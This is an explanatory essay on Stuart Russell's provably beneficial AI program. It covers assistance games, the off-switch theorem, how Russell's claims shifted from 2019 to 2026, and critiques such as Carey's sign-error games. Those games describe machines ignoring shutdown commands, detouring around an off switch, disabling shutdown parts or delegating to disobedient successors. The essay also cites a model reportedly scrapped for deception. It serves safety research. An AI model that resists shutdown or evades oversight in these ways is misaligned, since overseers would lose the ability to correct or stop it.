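# Do later statements of provably beneficial AI concede the objections to assistance games?

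## What does the provably beneficial AI program propose?

Provably beneficial AI is a research program that aims for AI systems that can be proved, under stated assumptions, to make people better off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, originated it. The program calls for machines that pursue what people want while remaining uncertain what that is. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask before acting and to let people correct it or switch it off, a reason it would lack if it were sure of its goal.

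Russell (2019) set out the program for general readers in *Human Compatible*. He had already presented the mathematics in two 2016 papers written with three Berkeley colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. The program is based at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a Berkeley research group with affiliates at other universities. CHAI's declared goal is to turn AI research in general "towards provably beneficial systems".

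Critics object that such a machine may stop deferring to people when its model of them is wrong, that the method needs a correct account of human irrationality, and that a machine can change the preferences it serves. Whether the program's proponents have since conceded any of this depends partly on what they claimed at first and how much they had already granted by 2019.

### The standard model

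Russell calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model". People build a machine that optimizes, give it an objective and let it run. The objective may be a goal to reach, a cost to minimize or a reward to maximize, but the designers always treat it as perfectly known. Control theory, statistics and operations research follow the same pattern. He thinks this pattern rests on a definition of intelligence carried over from humans, by which an agent is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives.

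It is hard to write the objective down correctly. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

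Mistakes of this sort did little harm while machines were weak and narrow, because someone could switch the machine off, fix the objective and try again. Russell argues that this remedy stops working as machines grow more capable. Almost any task goes unfinished if the machine is off, so almost any fixed objective gives a capable machine a reason to stay on. As he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine could reach this conclusion through competent planning towards its objective, without any survival instinct. The same planning could lead it to gather resources, or to deceive people about its objective until they can no longer interfere.

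One possible fix, suggested by the logician Moshe Vardi, is to give the robot the goal of fetching the coffee without disabling its off switch. Russell, who would later call for "red lines" on AI behaviour, criticised this idea in 2019 because a robot could keep to the wording and still put a moat full of piranhas around the switch. He compares the drafting problem to tax law, where legislators have failed for thousands of years to close every loophole. He concludes that the best protection against a clever tax avoider is to make it want to pay, which for machines means making them want to defer.

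### Three principles

In place of the standard model Russell offers three principles. He means them as a guide for researchers, and does not intend them as laws for a machine to read and obey. In paraphrase:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the outset the machine is unsure what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate evidence about what people prefer is what people do.

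"Preference" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. It is like the choice you would make between two possible future lives after watching a film of each in full detail. Preferences are personal, so the machine does not carry one approved set of values, and in principle it could keep a separate predictive model for each person on Earth. It also does not adopt the preferences it observes. Russell gives the example of an official who demands bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's education. A machine watching him should learn that he badly wants his children to do well and look for ways to help without hurting anyone else, rather than learn to take bribes itself.

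The first principle gives the machine no reason of its own to survive, though it may protect itself because its owner would dislike paying for repairs. The principle also raises two hard questions that Russell postpones. One is how to weigh different people's preferences against each other, and his provisional answer is to count everyone equally. The other is whether people have stable preferences at all. He calls that notion an idealization, and he conceded in 2019, before most of the criticism, that the plasticity of human preferences "presents a serious philosophical challenge to the very idea of provably beneficial AI".

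The second principle, that the machine is uncertain about its objective, matters most. A machine that is certain of its objective has nothing to learn from a person shouting at it to stop, because it already rates its plan as the best one. An uncertain machine can treat the shout as evidence of what the person wants. Under the third principle, such evidence comes from human behaviour. This creates a difficulty, because people make mistakes and their choices reflect their preferences only imperfectly. The machine therefore needs a human model, which is a set of assumptions about how a person's preferences and errors produce that person's behaviour.

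### What "provably" means

The word "provably" suggests more confidence than Russell expressed. He sketched the kind of theorem he would eventually like to see. It would show that, with very high probability, a machine with specified components and learning algorithms, in a specified setting, will behave in a way that is worth nearly as much to humans as the best behaviour possible for any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities. The guarantee would have to hold however clever the components become. In 2019 he described the field as a long way from proving anything like this for really intelligent machines in the real world.

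Russell also spends several pages on how proofs fail. Engineers who calculate with perfectly rigid beams have to check whether real beams are rigid enough. Attackers have recovered passwords by listening to the keyboard, even though cryptographers had proved the digital protocols secure, because the proofs didn't cover the physical computer. The theorems about beneficial machines assume a rational human, and he grants that this assumption is probably much worse than the engineer's. He warns his colleagues against rescuing a failed safety proof by strengthening its assumptions. At that point the program had a handful of theorems about small, idealized games.

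### The assistance game

Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a technique for inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. A reward function gives each outcome a numerical score for how good it is. The observer starts with a range of candidate reward functions and shifts weight towards those that best explain what the agent does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in using IRL directly. First, a robot that copies the reward function of a person who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal that the person gets coffee. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if no robot were watching. But watching someone brew coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn, so people who want a robot's help will slow down, explain, and show it where the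 spare beans are.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes treating the human and the machine as players in one game. The paper calls this game CIRL, but it is now usually called the assistance game.

1. Before play begins, chance selects a starting state of the world and a parameter θ, which fixes what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities of the draw. These form the machine's prior over human preferences.
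2. The human sees θ. The machine does not.
3. In each round both players see the current state and choose an action. The next state depends on what both of them did.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones.
5. The machine observes the human's action and updates its probabilities over θ. Then the next round begins.

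The update in the last step follows Bayes's rule. The new probability of a given θ is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability that a human with that θ would have acted as this one did:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

The machine interprets a person's actions using a human model, which describes how it expects people with different preferences to behave. The same action can mean quite different things under different models, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this dependence on the human's entire policy a distinctive feature of assistance games.

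A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that together earn the highest expected total reward. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, so nobody has to program in either behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that there is always an optimal pair that depends only on the current state and the machine's current probabilities over θ, so the machine can discard most of the history. They caution that the optimal pair is the best that human and machine could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, and that a real machine would have to cope with people who had made no such agreement.

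Russell illustrates the game with paperclips and staples. For his human, Harriet, the value of one paperclip and the value of one staple add up to one dollar, and the machine considers every split equally likely. Harriet moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her and a staple 55. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With the machine watching, she should make one of each, worth $1.00, because the machine then makes 50 of each, worth $50.00, for a total of $51.00. If she made two staples, the machine would make 90 staples, worth $49.50, for a total of $50.60.

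Solving the game for every split shows what the machine can infer from each of Harriet's choices. If she makes two staples, she values a paperclip at less than 44.6 cents. If she makes two paperclips, she values one at more than 55.4 cents, and if she makes one of each, the value is somewhere in between. The machine never learns the exact figure and hardly needs to. An IRL algorithm that assumed Harriet was working alone would wrongly infer from one of each that she was exactly indifferent.

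The definition is still recognizable, though researchers have loosened parts of it. In the 2016 game, θ never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows it to change from round to round and lets the machine see each round's reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025), partly funded by a grant to CHAI, proposes assistance games as a possible alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training AI assistants on people's judgments of their answers. It argues that the game could remove incentives to deceive that the feedback method creates.

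### The off-switch result

The program's best-known theorem concerns shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. The machine is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the machine does not. The machine can act without waiting for the human; switch itself off, which has value 0; or defer, by announcing its plan and waiting for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

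In Russell's version, the machine is Harriet's personal assistant and the action is booking her into an expensive hotel. The machine does not know how she would weigh the comfort against the price. Its prior treats every net value from −40 to +60 as equally likely.

The midpoint of the range is +10, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If the only alternative were switching off, the machine would book and run a 40 percent risk of making Harriet unhappy. If the machine can also defer to Harriet, she says yes in the 60 percent of cases where the hotel has positive value for her, and the average value across those cases is 30. In the other 40 percent she says no and the value is 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

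| Machine's choice | Harriet would like the hotel (60%, average +30) | Harriet would dislike it (40%, average −20) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | +30 | −20 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to Harriet | +30 | 0 | 18 |

Deferring is worth 8 points more than booking because Harriet's veto prevents a 40 percent chance of a hotel worth −20 on average. Deferring is also better when the machine expects the booking to be bad on average. If the hotel's value ranges from −60 to +40, the average is −10, and a machine acting alone would switch off. If it defers, there is a 40 percent chance that Harriet approves a hotel worth 20 on average, so deferring is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8.

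None of this depends on the particular numbers. When Harriet decides correctly, deferring yields U if U is positive and 0 if it is negative, which is to say the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, that is at least as much as acting would yield, and at least as much as switching off would yield. What holds in every single case also holds on average, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the expected value by the machine's own probabilities. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a classic theorem of decision theory, on which free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

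How much better deferring is depends on how much doubt remains. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) reworks the example with a range from −10 to +90, so that the machine is 90 percent sure Harriet wants the room. Booking is then worth 40 and deferring 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. In the original case, the machine would still defer if asking made Harriet 7 points worse off, but here a loss of 1 point is enough to stop it. If the range is instead 0 to 100, both choices are worth 50, and the machine gains nothing by asking because it can already predict that Harriet will say yes.

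The theorem still holds when deferring and acting tie, since deferring is no worse, but a tie is a weak basis for safety. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine certain of U finds deferring optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. If there is any chance she will answer wrongly, the machine does better to bypass her. This is why the program emphasizes uncertainty so heavily, and why the 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook could present the link between uncertainty and deference as an "if and only if".

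The result also depends on the machine treating Harriet's decision as a judgment about the plan. Suppose it expected her to press the switch at random half the time, whatever the hotel was worth to her. Deferring would then be worth half of 10, which is less than the 10 expected from booking at once. A random shutdown, like a power cut caused by lightning, gives the machine no information about U, so the machine has reason to prevent it.

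### What the result assumes

Since the algebra is simple and sound, the dispute is about its premises. Four of them matter most.

- The human knows the payoff and decides correctly. Harriet need not be able to write her preferences down, but her yes or no has to match them. Objections about human irrationality attack this premise, as do objections about preferences that the machine itself can change.
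- The prior does not exclude the truth. The misspecification objection is that a machine which has ruled out Harriet's real preferences from the start can never learn them, and may become confident of something false.
- Both players see the same facts. Against this stands an objection from private information, which Russell helped to develop: Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, with Russell among the co-authors, show that a machine which knows things the human does not will sometimes avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational.
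- Waiting costs nothing. The objection known as "fully updated deference" starts here, holding that a machine will stop deferring once it expects to learn nothing more from humans that is worth the cost.

Neth adds some premises that are easier to overlook. The machine has to maximize expected utility, be certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes's rule, and receive Harriet's answer undistorted. These are substantial demands. A machine designed to give extra weight to worst cases can have good reason to refuse free information, because the information might mislead it, and exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves pointed out another limit, which is that the human's decision is the only source of information about U in their game. If there were a second source, the machine might disable the switch, learn what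 it needed from that source, and decide for itself.

*Human Compatible* already relaxes several of these premises. Russell supposes that asking Harriet has some drawback, and finds that a nearly certain machine asks less. He also lets her make mistakes, and finds that the machine defers to her less. He calls each result "as it should be", and gives the example of a self-driving car that ought not to let a naughty two-year-old passenger shut it down in the middle of a freeway. Deference in the program was therefore always conditional on the machine's own estimate that the human's judgment is worth having, and a critic can accept all the mathematics and still distrust that estimate. Russell calls the case of priors that exclude the truth "less benign". He advises designers never to rule out a possible preference in advance, but admits that he knows of no working machine that achieves this.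 He is nonetheless confident that the connection between deference and uncertainty will survive such complications.

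## What have its proponents said since 2019, and how strongly?

Since 2019, Russell has largely made the public case for provably beneficial AI himself. His co-authors have mostly written technical papers, while he has explained the program to students, legislators, journalists and other researchers. In the year to April 2023 alone, he made hundreds of appearances as an invited speaker or in the media, according to CHAI's annual *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023). He stated the central guarantee more or less strongly depending on his audience and how much time or space he had, so a comparison has to start from his fullest statement, the 2019 book.

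### The 2019 baseline

In the *Human Compatible* chapter "Complications: Us", Russell lists problems for his own proposal. People are nearly always carrying out a deeply nested plan, so a single action reveals little about what they ultimately want. The self that lives through an experience and the self that remembers it may have different preferences, and it is unclear which a machine should serve. Preferences also change over time. Russell concludes that AI researchers will need help from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to work out how human preferences produce behaviour.

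This makes it harder to date a concession. When Russell describes human irrationality as an open problem in 2024, he is repeating a point he published before most of his critics wrote. A new concession has to go beyond the book, for instance by withdrawing a result or giving up hope of solving a problem he had expected to solve.

Russell was equally clear from the start that nobody can give a machine a perfect objective. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* reported that argument to general readers in January 2020.

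### "If and only if"

The strongest wording of the shutdown result appeared in 2020, in the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Almost fifteen hundred colleges and universities use the book. In the first chapter, Russell and Norvig write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective, and they refer to Chapter 16 for the demonstration.

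In Chapter 16's hotel example, deferring to Harriet is better than booking the hotel because her veto prevents losses. This advantage falls to zero only when the machine assigns no probability to her disliking the hotel.

Readers who follow AI safety objected that the sentence in the first chapter generalizes a fact about one small game to all machines. The "only if" half is false for machines in general. A machine rewarded for being off would accept shutdown even if it had no uncertainty, and researchers have since discussed building such machines. A penalty on side effects can also make a machine accept shutdown in some situations, even if it has no model of the human. Even within an assistance game, a machine might let its human press the off switch if it were certain that she enjoyed pressing it for its own sake.

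The "if" half also needs qualifying, because a machine can be unsure how much Harriet would value the room but sure that she wants it. Chapter 16 correctly states the condition as doubt about whether the proposed action is good or bad for her.

One reader suggested reading the sentence charitably, as a claim about only the incentive that Chapter 16 analyzes in a machine playing an assistance game. This reader thought the hotel story was a reasonable way to introduce the topic, but agreed that Russell and Norvig should not have made the opening chapter sound as if it covered machines in general. That seems right. The sentence is wrong as written, though the complaint doesn't affect the result in Chapter 16. The mistake still matters somewhat, because many students will remember the sentence and few will work through the chapter that qualifies it.

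### The essays of 2022

Russell published two essays in 2022 that set out the program's results in nearly identical words. He wrote the longer one for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose readers come from many disciplines, and the shorter one for a volume on digital humanism. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, the longer essay, lists three results:

- "Under certain assumptions about the support and bias" of its prior, a robot that solves an assistance game "has nonnegative value to humans".
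- A robot that is uncertain about human preferences has "a nonnegative incentive" to let people switch it off, and in general it will defer to human control.
- The robot will generally avoid changing parts of the world whose value to people it does not know. Even if it knows nothing about their preferences, it will act to widen their options.

"Nonnegative" is weaker than the textbook's "positive" because it allows for zero, so it covers the case in which the machine is sure that Harriet wants the room, which "positive" did not. The claim about value uses the same word, so it means only that people will on average be no worse off with the robot than without it. That is well short of the near-optimal service that Russell hoped in 2019 to prove.

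In the essay, Russell explicitly makes the robot's value to people depend on conditions about the prior, but he attaches no such conditions to its incentive to accept shutdown. This difference is partly justified, because the shutdown result compares options by the robot's own probabilities and so holds even if those probabilities are badly wrong. Whether people benefit from the robot's choice does depend on the prior.

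But the shutdown result also requires the human to be at least somewhat rational. The essay's one-sentence version omits that condition and, read literally, is false. In Neth's version of the hotel example, with estimates from −10 to +90, booking is worth 40 and deferring to a faultless Harriet is worth 40.5. If she instead gives the wrong answer one time in fifty, deferring is worth 0.98 × 40.5 − 0.02 × 0.5, or about 39.7. The machine then does better to book without asking, even though it is still uncertain about her preferences.

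Russell seems open about the problem. He cites the 2016 paper for the result, and a few paragraphs later he names human irrationality as the first difficulty in learning preferences from behaviour. In his example, a machine that assumed perfect rationality might infer from a chess player's blunder that the player wanted to lose. He also says that researchers must rebuild search, planning and reinforcement learning without assuming a known objective, and must decide how a machine should weigh different people's interests. He counts the plasticity of preferences among the important open problems too. He turns to the politics of adopting the new model only after this, supposing "for the sake of argument, that all these obstacles can be overcome".

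His broadest claim in the essay is that uncertainty about objectives is "crucial" to building provably beneficial systems of arbitrary intelligence. He is claiming that uncertainty is necessary, which is much weaker than claiming it is sufficient.

### Lawmakers and the public, 2022–2023

In October 2022, Russell delivered the Lord Speaker's Lecture at the UK Parliament, and two days later he opened a meeting of AI safety researchers in Haifa. The release of ChatGPT that November brought him a much larger audience. In March 2023 he attended a meeting on AI at 10 Downing Street, and in April he met the staff of several US senators, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer.

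Proponents also began to use "provably" slightly more broadly, to cover how engineers build and check a system as well as theorems about what the system has an incentive to do. In the *Progress Report* of May 2023, Russell and his staff describe a major thread of CHAI's work as the attempt to create "provably safe and beneficial AI". They say that it must be possible to prove that a system will work "across a wide range of both expected and unexpected situations", but they do not claim to have met this requirement for future systems. CHAI had held a workshop under the same name in October 2022, where 51 participants from fields such as formal methods, control theory and safety engineering worked towards a research agenda for verifiable systems.

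Russell said less about conditions to general audiences. In May, CNN (2023) reported that he called for rebuilding AI on a different foundation "to ensure our control over the ...", and added that this would not settle whose hands the technology falls into. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, which appears in CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell stressed that nobody knows the internal principles on which large language models operate. He told the senators that regulation had a huge role in both the short and long term.

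Penguin reissued Russell's *Human Compatible* in Britain on September 28, 2023, with a new afterword. The paperback's copyright page reads "Reprinted with an Afterword", which suggests that the 2019 chapters, including their admissions, were largely unchanged. The publisher credits Russell with a way to "guarantee that machines pursue our objectives, not theirs" in its description of the book, reproduced in CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023). The description is advertising and therefore poor evidence of what Russell believes, but it shows how readers could come to expect a guarantee from a book that describes general proofs as a long way off.

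### The 2024 talk

In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a July talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) said he had spent more than a decade looking for a mathematical problem whose solution people would be guaranteed to be happy with, no matter how well a machine solved it. He offered the assistance game as the candidate. He said that if machines solve that game, you hope, "and I think under certain assumptions we can prove", that people will be happy with the result.

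Russell hedged three times in that sentence and did not tell the audience what the assumptions were. He then described the behaviour of such machines almost without hedging: they will defer to people, change only what they are sure people want changed, and in the extreme case be happy for people to switch them off. Shortly afterwards he warned of failures that arise when the players cannot observe everything. The paper he wrote with Garber and colleagues that year describes one such failure, in which a machine avoids shutdown because of something only it knows. His description of shutdown therefore fits the original, fully observed game better than the general case.

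Russell acknowledged what was missing in much of the talk. He said his group was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy an assistance-game system instead. He called it "really important" to understand how real people fall short of rationality, and described the plasticity of preferences as a major philosophical problem on which there was some progress. He also said nobody had properly formulated or proved the conjecture that many machines, all trying to help people, will not get in each other's way. Yet he told the same audience that provably beneficial systems, with formal mathematical guarantees, were the only acceptable option. He then proposed red lines that developers would have to prove their systems will not cross.

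### The October 2026 interview

Two years later, headlines suggested that Russell had given up. He was interviewed for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* in the week after OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said. InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview has a blunter title, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), or "It is impossible to fully align AI with human interests".

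InternetUA reports that Russell first used the term "alignment" for the goals of machines in 2014 and now regrets it. He thinks it leads people to believe that the only solution is a machine that agrees with us perfectly, knows exactly what we want and helps us get it. He said that goal is unattainable. He also rejected the idea that alignment is a one-time process, after which people can leave the system to run by itself.

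None of this amounts to abandoning the program. A machine that knows exactly what people want is the standard model with a better objective, and Russell's proposal starts from the claim that nobody can build such a machine. He made that argument in January 2020 and repeated it in both 2022 essays. In an earlier talk he said that the machine's uncertainty about human preferences was less a principle than a statement of fact. The magazine article *AI and Uncertainty*, in circulation by mid-2024, traces the idea to an evening on the Paris Metro in 2014, when Russell decided that designers should build systems that work with people instead of giving a machine an objective and stepping back. In the same article he calls the machine's uncertainty about human objectives permanent.

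In 2026 he took back only a word. The Information lists assistance games among the topics of the interview, and InternetUA does not report that he withdrew them. But InternetUA also quotes nothing from him about uncertain machines or theorems, so its account does not show how confident he still is in the proofs. His practical demand was that governments certify AI models before release, as they do airliners. Calling a machine's uncertainty permanent does not make it so, and his 2022 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was about whether a machine would eventually learn enough to stop deferring.

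| Date | Statement and audience | Central claim | Conditions given with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | *Human Compatible*, general readers | Uncertain machines have reason to defer | Many, including a warning that general proofs are far off |
| 2020 | Textbook, students | Positive incentive to accept shutdown if and only if uncertain | None in the opening chapter |
| 2022 | Russell's longer essay, scholars in many fields | Nonnegative value to people; nonnegative incentive to accept shutdown | On the prior, for the claim about value only |
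| May 2023 | Russell's annual report, readers interested in CHAI | Proof must cover expected and unexpected situations | Put forward as an aim |
| July 2024 | Russell's talk, safety researchers | People will be happy with the result | "Certain assumptions", which he did not list |
| October 2026 | Interview with The Information, technology and business readers | Perfect alignment is unattainable | No theorem mentioned in InternetUA's account |

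### Was the presentation too confident?

Some researchers who share Russell's worries about AI thought he overstated what his approach could do. One complained that the textbook and *Human Compatible* repeatedly read as if the right kind of uncertainty would solve the alignment problem, when it would at best contribute to a solution. Another estimated that assistance games provide less than 5 percent of the conceptual work needed to solve the problem, and found Russell's tone in *Human Compatible* far more confident than even 5 percent would justify.

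The reply came from a researcher who had summarized the book for a newsletter and ranked assistance games above most of the rival ideas under discussion. He compared them to the rocket equation, an exciting discovery that still left nearly all the work of reaching the Moon to be done. He said that the book lists plenty of unsolved problems and that an author writing for the general public cannot put "probably" in every sentence. But he also thought that if researchers seriously tried to make the approach work, there was about a 50% chance that one of the standing objections would prove fatal. Anyone who learned about the program from the textbook's opening chapter would be surprised that one of its defenders gave such odds.

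Russell tends to put his strongest wording in one-sentence summaries and give the conditions some paragraphs or chapters later. A careful reader of the whole book or essay gets a fair account, but someone who reads only the summary gets a stronger claim than the proofs support. The 2020 textbook is bolder than the book that preceded it, so the wording did not simply soften as criticism accumulated.

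### Five verdicts

A fair comparison with the critics therefore has to consider more than the headline sentences. There are five possible verdicts on what has happened to an objection since 2019, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

- An objection is answered if the program's proponents have produced a proof, an argument or a working system that meets it in the form the critics gave it. A solution to an easier version is not enough.
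- It is conceded if they admit in their own words that the problem is unsolved. The concession is new only if it goes further than the 2019 book did.
- A claim is narrowed if they keep it but add a condition. This takes two texts, an earlier one without the condition and a later one with it. The move from a "positive" incentive in 2020 to a "nonnegative" one in 2022 is a small example.
- An objection is disputed if they give reasons for rejecting it and the disagreement remains.
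- It is dropped if they once discussed it and no longer mention it, in several later texts where it would have been relevant.

In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell clearly disputed an objection based on pluralism. The magazine had argued that aligning AI with universal values must mean recognizing plural beliefs and contesting worldviews. Russell agreed that values are plural but called the problem "far from impossible to handle", citing the example of a simple utilitarian AI that maximizes the total utility of all humanity. His reply is a reason to doubt that pluralism defeats the program, but it does not settle how to compare one person's utility with another's, which he listed as an open issue in 2022.

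The same objection can receive more than one verdict, because proponents may answer it for a small game and concede it for the real world. Technical papers count as well as speeches. When Russell publishes a proof that a machine will sometimes avoid shutdown, he narrows the earlier result, whether or not he mentions the proof in his lectures.

Dropping is the hardest to establish, because people leave things out for many reasons. Russell's two 2022 essays, which share much of their text, show this. In the longer one he discusses human irrationality at length as an open problem. In the shorter one he mentions only that researchers can extend the game to imperfectly rational humans, and says there are too many open problems to list. Someone who read only the shorter essay might wrongly conclude that he had stopped worrying about irrationality. In the 2024 talk he told the audience, "I'm going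 to skip over the other things." Omissions from press interviews are even weaker evidence, because journalists choose which answers to print. An omission becomes evidence of dropping when it recurs in long or technical texts on the subject of the objection.

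## Does the machine still defer when its model is wrong?

Uncertainty about what people want protects them only if the machine is uncertain about the right things. In Russell's hotel example, the machine's prior for the room's value to Harriet runs from −40 to +60, so it asks her before booking. Suppose a designer instead gives it a prior that runs only from +10 to +60, and the room is actually worth −30 to her.

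The machine is still uncertain how much Harriet values the room, but it is now sure that she wants it. Booking at once has an expected value of 35, the midpoint of the range. Deferring is also worth 35, because the machine expects her to say yes whatever the exact figure. The off-switch theorem allows for this tie, but the machine then has no positive reason to ask, and it will book if waiting would lose even 1 point. In the original version, it would have accepted a loss of up to 8 points to hear her answer.

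| Machine's choice | Expected value by the machine's estimate | Actual value to Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 35 | −30 |
| Defer, if waiting costs 1 | 34 | −1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The machine saves what it takes to be 1 point and costs Harriet 29.

Harriet's protests would not correct the machine either. Suppose it assumes that she gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred, whatever the room is worth to her. A "no" is then equally likely for every value between +10 and +60, so Bayes's rule leaves the machine's probabilities unchanged, and repeating the "no" would not change them either. The rule can't give weight to a possibility that the prior leaves out. With this error rate, the machine would skip the question even without a waiting cost, because deferring would be worth 0.99 × 35, or 34.65, compared with 35 for acting at once.

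### Four conditions for a shutdown button

Ryan Carey developed this objection at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) introduced his work as a response to "The Off-Switch Game". Carey judged assistance games by a standard that Nate Soares and three co-authors proposed in "Corrigibility" (2015).

Soares and his co-authors defined a corrigible system broadly, and Carey and Everitt (2023) quote the definition at length in *Human Control*. Such a system tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

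For the shutdown button in particular, they set out four narrower conditions about incentives:

1. The machine has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself.
4. It has an incentive to create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.

The third condition rules out a machine that is safe only because it shuts itself down immediately. The fourth rules out a machine that obeys the shutdown button but first hands its work to a successor that won't obey it.

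### Carey's sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017, revised 2018), Carey built a family of small games in which the machine breaks each of these conditions. At each step the human recommends an action and the machine decides whether to follow it. The human's preferences are either θ = 0 or θ = 1, with equal probability, and the machine does not know which. A safe action is worth 1 in both cases, while a risky action is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1.

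A correctly programmed machine follows the recommendation, because the recommendation shows which kind of human is giving it. But in 10 percent of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The machine does not account for the possibility that its reward function is wrong.

The faulty machine has the same uncertainty about θ as the correct one, but this no longer affects its choice, because its model rates the risky action as better for both kinds of human. Under that model, a recommendation to play safe can only be a mistake, so the machine ignores it and takes the risk. In 5 percent of all games, the machine is faulty and the human is the kind who loses 50. These games lower the expected value by 2.5, while the other 95 percent can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever she recommends.

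Carey then gives the human an off switch, which she can use after the machine has chosen the risky action but before the damage is done. He tries several ways of making the switch work, with the same sign error in each.

| What the designers add | What the faulty machine does when the human wants it to stop | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| An off switch that the machine may obey or ignore | Ignores the command and carries on | 1 |
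| A hard-coded rule that it must obey the shutdown command | Shuts down | None |
| The same rule, where the machine can take a route around the switch | Takes the other route, so the command never reaches it | 2 and 4 |
| The same rule and route, plus a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a machine with no fault | 3 |
| The same rule and route, plus a reward that makes up for what shutdown costs it; the detour costs a little | Shuts down | None |
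| The same, but the detour earns a little | Takes the detour | 2 and 4 |

The hard-coded rule works while the machine has no way around it. The human recommends the safe action every time and orders a shutdown if the machine moves toward the risky one. A working machine then earns her 1 and a faulty one 0, so the game is worth 0.9. If there is a way around the switch, the faulty machine takes it because, by its calculation, shutdown would lose it a large reward. Carey notes that this workaround could equally represent a machine removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, which is why the fourth condition fails along with the second.

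The last two rows show tests of "utility indifference", an older proposal to compensate the machine for shutdown with exactly the utility it would have expected from staying on. The human can stop the machine if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but not if it would gain slightly, for example by finding some small use for the switch's parts. Carey thought a small gain was as realistic as a small loss. He also considered keeping the machine exactly indifferent at every moment, but then its choice is often undefined.

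He chose the numbers to make the human lose, so the games give no indication of how often real systems would contain such an error. They do prove that uncertainty about human preferences is not sufficient for deference. A defender can reply that the machine should have doubted its reward function as well as θ, and in the first game that would be enough. Suppose the faulty machine gave the correct formula one chance in ten. It would start with a 5 percent probability that the risky action costs the human 50. It also assumes that she chooses at random less than 1 percent of the time, so with two options it expects a wrong recommendation less than half a percent of the time. If she recommends the safe action, the probability rises to at least

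(0.05 × 0.995) / (0.05 × 0.995 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 0.91

and the machine plays safe.

This repair works because someone foresaw the error and included the correct formula among the possibilities. Carey answers that a machine protected only in this way would have to be "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter". Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and sets of values is intractable, so designers will rely on shortcuts, each of which can contain a mistake. He adds that a wrong prior would cause the same failures in trivially modified versions of his games, and that a wrong discount rate for future rewards would cause related failures.

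### What the proponents had already found

The program's own researchers had studied wrong models a few months before Carey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that a robot's models of complex things like human preferences are almost certain to be incorrect, and measured what happens when the models are wrong.

In each round of Milli and colleagues' simulation, the human chooses among ten actions, each scored on ten features. Her preferences are weights on those features. She orders the action she thinks best, with some random error, and the robot either obeys or picks another action that it predicts she will like better. They recorded how often the robot obeyed and its "autonomy advantage", which is the extra reward the human received compared with blind obedience.

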